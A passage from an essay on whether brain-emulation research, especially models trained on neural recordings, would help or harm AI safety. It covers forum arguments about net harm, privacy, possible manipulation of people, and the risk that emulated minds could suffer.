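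The author calls this calculation deliberately stylised. The 1 per cent comes from multiplying two guesses of 10 per cent, and raising both to 50 per cent would make the estimated benefit 25 times as large.

### What changes with an activity-trained model

The author's replies are about structural emulations, and some are weaker when applied to a cheap network trained on recordings. The objections about running costs and about the scan killing the person mostly disappear. A living volunteer could answer the same questions as the model, so researchers could find and correct its mistakes. The objection about timing also weakens, but only for general models of human responses, since a faithful model of one person would probably still come late.

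The objections about trust are stronger for these models than for a faithful emulation. The author accepts that a faithful emulation would have human values by construction, but a network trained mostly on cortical recordings from many people might not. The network would also learn by predicting human data, as language models do, so it is harder to see what researchers could learn from it that they couldn't learn from a language model.

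Models trained on neural activity drift over long rollouts, so they might be most useful as copies that run for only a short time. A commenter on the forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects researchers to build models that imitate a person for some number of seconds. Many of these models could then work together, each answering a small part of a question and passing other parts to further copies. The post's author asked how a thirty-second imitation of a human would improve on a modern AI system that can run for longer.

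Errors would also be a problem. If a task needed 1,000 short answers and each had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, ten would be wrong on average. Other copies of the model could check the work, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Activity-trained models would be easier to enhance. According to Rao, participants at the 2024 Berkeley workshop saw it as a benefit that lo-fi models would be easy to modify and compatible with current tools such as transformers. But because the models would be easy to modify, anyone who obtained one could train away whatever human restraint it had.

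### The argument that emulation research does net harm

The net-harm post accepts that a true human emulation could be very good for humanity, since the emulated person could become more intelligent and perhaps prevent a disaster caused by AI. But it argues that the work needed to get there is dangerous. Researchers would first have to build partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a neuron or of a piece of cortex. Each would capture something that makes human brains powerful, and AI developers, who are better placed than anyone to exploit it, could use it in systems that have no human values.

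On this view, solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem does harm, and only finishing does good. For illustration, suppose the partial results do an amount of harm *H* whether or not the project finishes, and finishing brings a benefit *B* with probability *p*. The research is worthwhile only if

*pB* > *H*

With a one in 20 chance of finishing, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm.

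The author considers ways around this and rejects them. A secret project might leak, and it would need so many people and so much equipment that a complete jump to a human emulation is implausible. A project that copied a brain without understanding it would still develop tools that others could use. According to the author, a company called Flourish has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", so such tools would have buyers.

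One commenter replied that AI companies are already progressing rapidly without help from neuroscience, so leaks would hardly matter. The post's author answered that people want emulations because they expect a human brain to have abilities that AI systems lack, and those abilities would be worth stealing. If governments halted AI research, emulation projects could also undermine the halt by continuing to discover new algorithms.

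The earlier memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, mainly because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. The net-harm post also says that few ideas have flowed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood so far. The two positions are partly compatible, since an average project may achieve so little that it contributes almost nothing to AI, while one that came close to a human emulation could contribute a great deal.

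The most detailed reply comes from a supporter of connectomics, who agrees that a project aimed at a full human emulation would probably be harmful but wants to judge each kind of research by what it would reveal. In this commenter's view, the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and a wiring diagram shows a brain at one moment, not how it changes. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, so a connectome would add little there. It would add much more to knowledge of the innate drives, which involve a few thousand distinct groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. AI developers have little reason to do this research themselves, because they don't need to know how compassion works to build a powerful system.

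The post's author was not persuaded that funders could tell safe projects from dangerous ones, given how often people have justified risky AI research on safety grounds. The author's main aim is to delay AGI, while the commenter would accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for progress on alignment.

### Whether recordings make the danger worse

Today's activity-trained models have little to offer an AI developer, because they use methods that came from AI and their weights don't change with experience. The connectomics supporter thinks a low-fidelity emulation would be worrying only if it could discover things that nobody knew, since language models already reproduce what people know.

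To copy a person for more than a few minutes, a model would have to learn as the person does, which is the ability the critics fear most. Because the model would already be an ordinary neural network, AI companies could enlarge it and train it further without first translating any biology. A structural emulation would need more work to adapt, but its developers would still have to discover the brain's learning rules, so a finished one would be dangerous in the same way.

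The author who made the net-harm argument has a related objection to filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning. Training a component that works is easier than training one that works the way the human part does, so each gap filled this way makes the system more capable but not much more human. A model trained on neural activity consists almost entirely of such components. In the same discussion, the author called a route based on connectomes "somewhat safer" than one based on large models of neural activity.

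The argument therefore seems weaker against current activity-trained models than against connectome projects that also study learning, but stronger against the models that supporters of activity training hope to build. The benefits of activity-trained models also look smaller, because cortical recordings reveal less about innate drives than a map of the hypothalamus would. This comparison applies only to models meant to replace people, and is no reason to avoid sensory twins or the classifier experiments.

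### Private data and the manipulation of people

The lo-fi group at the Berkeley workshop hoped its models would help treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. Rao reports that it was also concerned about privacy, misuse of data and the ethics of simulating human cognition. The group called for open data, but that is hard to reconcile with privacy when the data come from people. Months of brain recordings combined with video and sound would document nearly everything a volunteer did, along with the conversations of people who had never agreed to take part, so removing the volunteer's name would not hide much.

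A trained model could be easier to steal than the recordings behind it. The readouts for 1,000 neurons in a sensory twin, with 512 weights each and four bytes per weight, would take about 2 megabytes. Anyone who already had the shared core would need only that file to run the twin. A volunteer who withdrew could ask for the file to be deleted, but the core would still contain whatever it had learned from the volunteer's data.

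Models of neurons can also help someone influence those neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes a method that only requires the subject to look at altered pictures. The researchers showed between 10,000 and 11,000 pictures, twice each, while recording neurons in IT, a high-level visual area. They fitted a robust image network to the responses, froze it, and used it to design changes to pictures that would push the neurons towards a chosen pattern of activity.

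Nobody could do this secretly to a stranger today, because fitting the model requires electrodes and a cooperative subject. A model of someone's choices would be a more practical tool for manipulation. A fraudster or an advertiser could try 10,000 versions of a message on the model overnight and send the person only the most effective one. The model would have to predict that person's reactions well, which no current brain model does. The workshop's participants listed the abuse of large behavioural and neural datasets, by AGI as well as by people, as a risk.

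### Suffering that nobody can check

The participants also listed s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A computer could run a million copies of one model, so a mistake about whether the model can suffer would be repeated a million times. They thought suffering would be harder to test for in lo-fi models than in structural ones. If a structural emulation reproduced all the relevant mechanisms of a brain, there would be some reason to think it felt what the brain felt. The only evidence from an activity-trained model would be its reports of pain, which it would learn to produce whether or not it felt any.

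Theories of consciousness disagree about whether such models would be conscious, so researchers have reason to be careful with models of people and animals, especially if they plan to make many copies.

Safety measures could themselves cause harm. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that developers have to avoid both building AI systems that threaten people and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, which they think would be extremely difficult. The easiest way to avoid both would be not to create systems that deserve consideration, but they doubt that this option is realistic or will last.

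With brain models, the conflict between safety research and the model's welfare is easy to see. To find out whether a model has an animal's drives, researchers would have to starve it, frighten it and offer it painful choices in simulation. If the model can feel, these tests would hurt it, and editing out its aggression or its wish to be free would raise the same objections as doing so to a person. Deleting a stolen or dangerous copy might also be wrong. Researchers could reduce the risk by testing models of simpler animals first, keeping simulations short and making no more copies than an experiment needs. But these limits would make a model of a person less useful for safety research, which would benefit most from running many copies for a long time under pressure.
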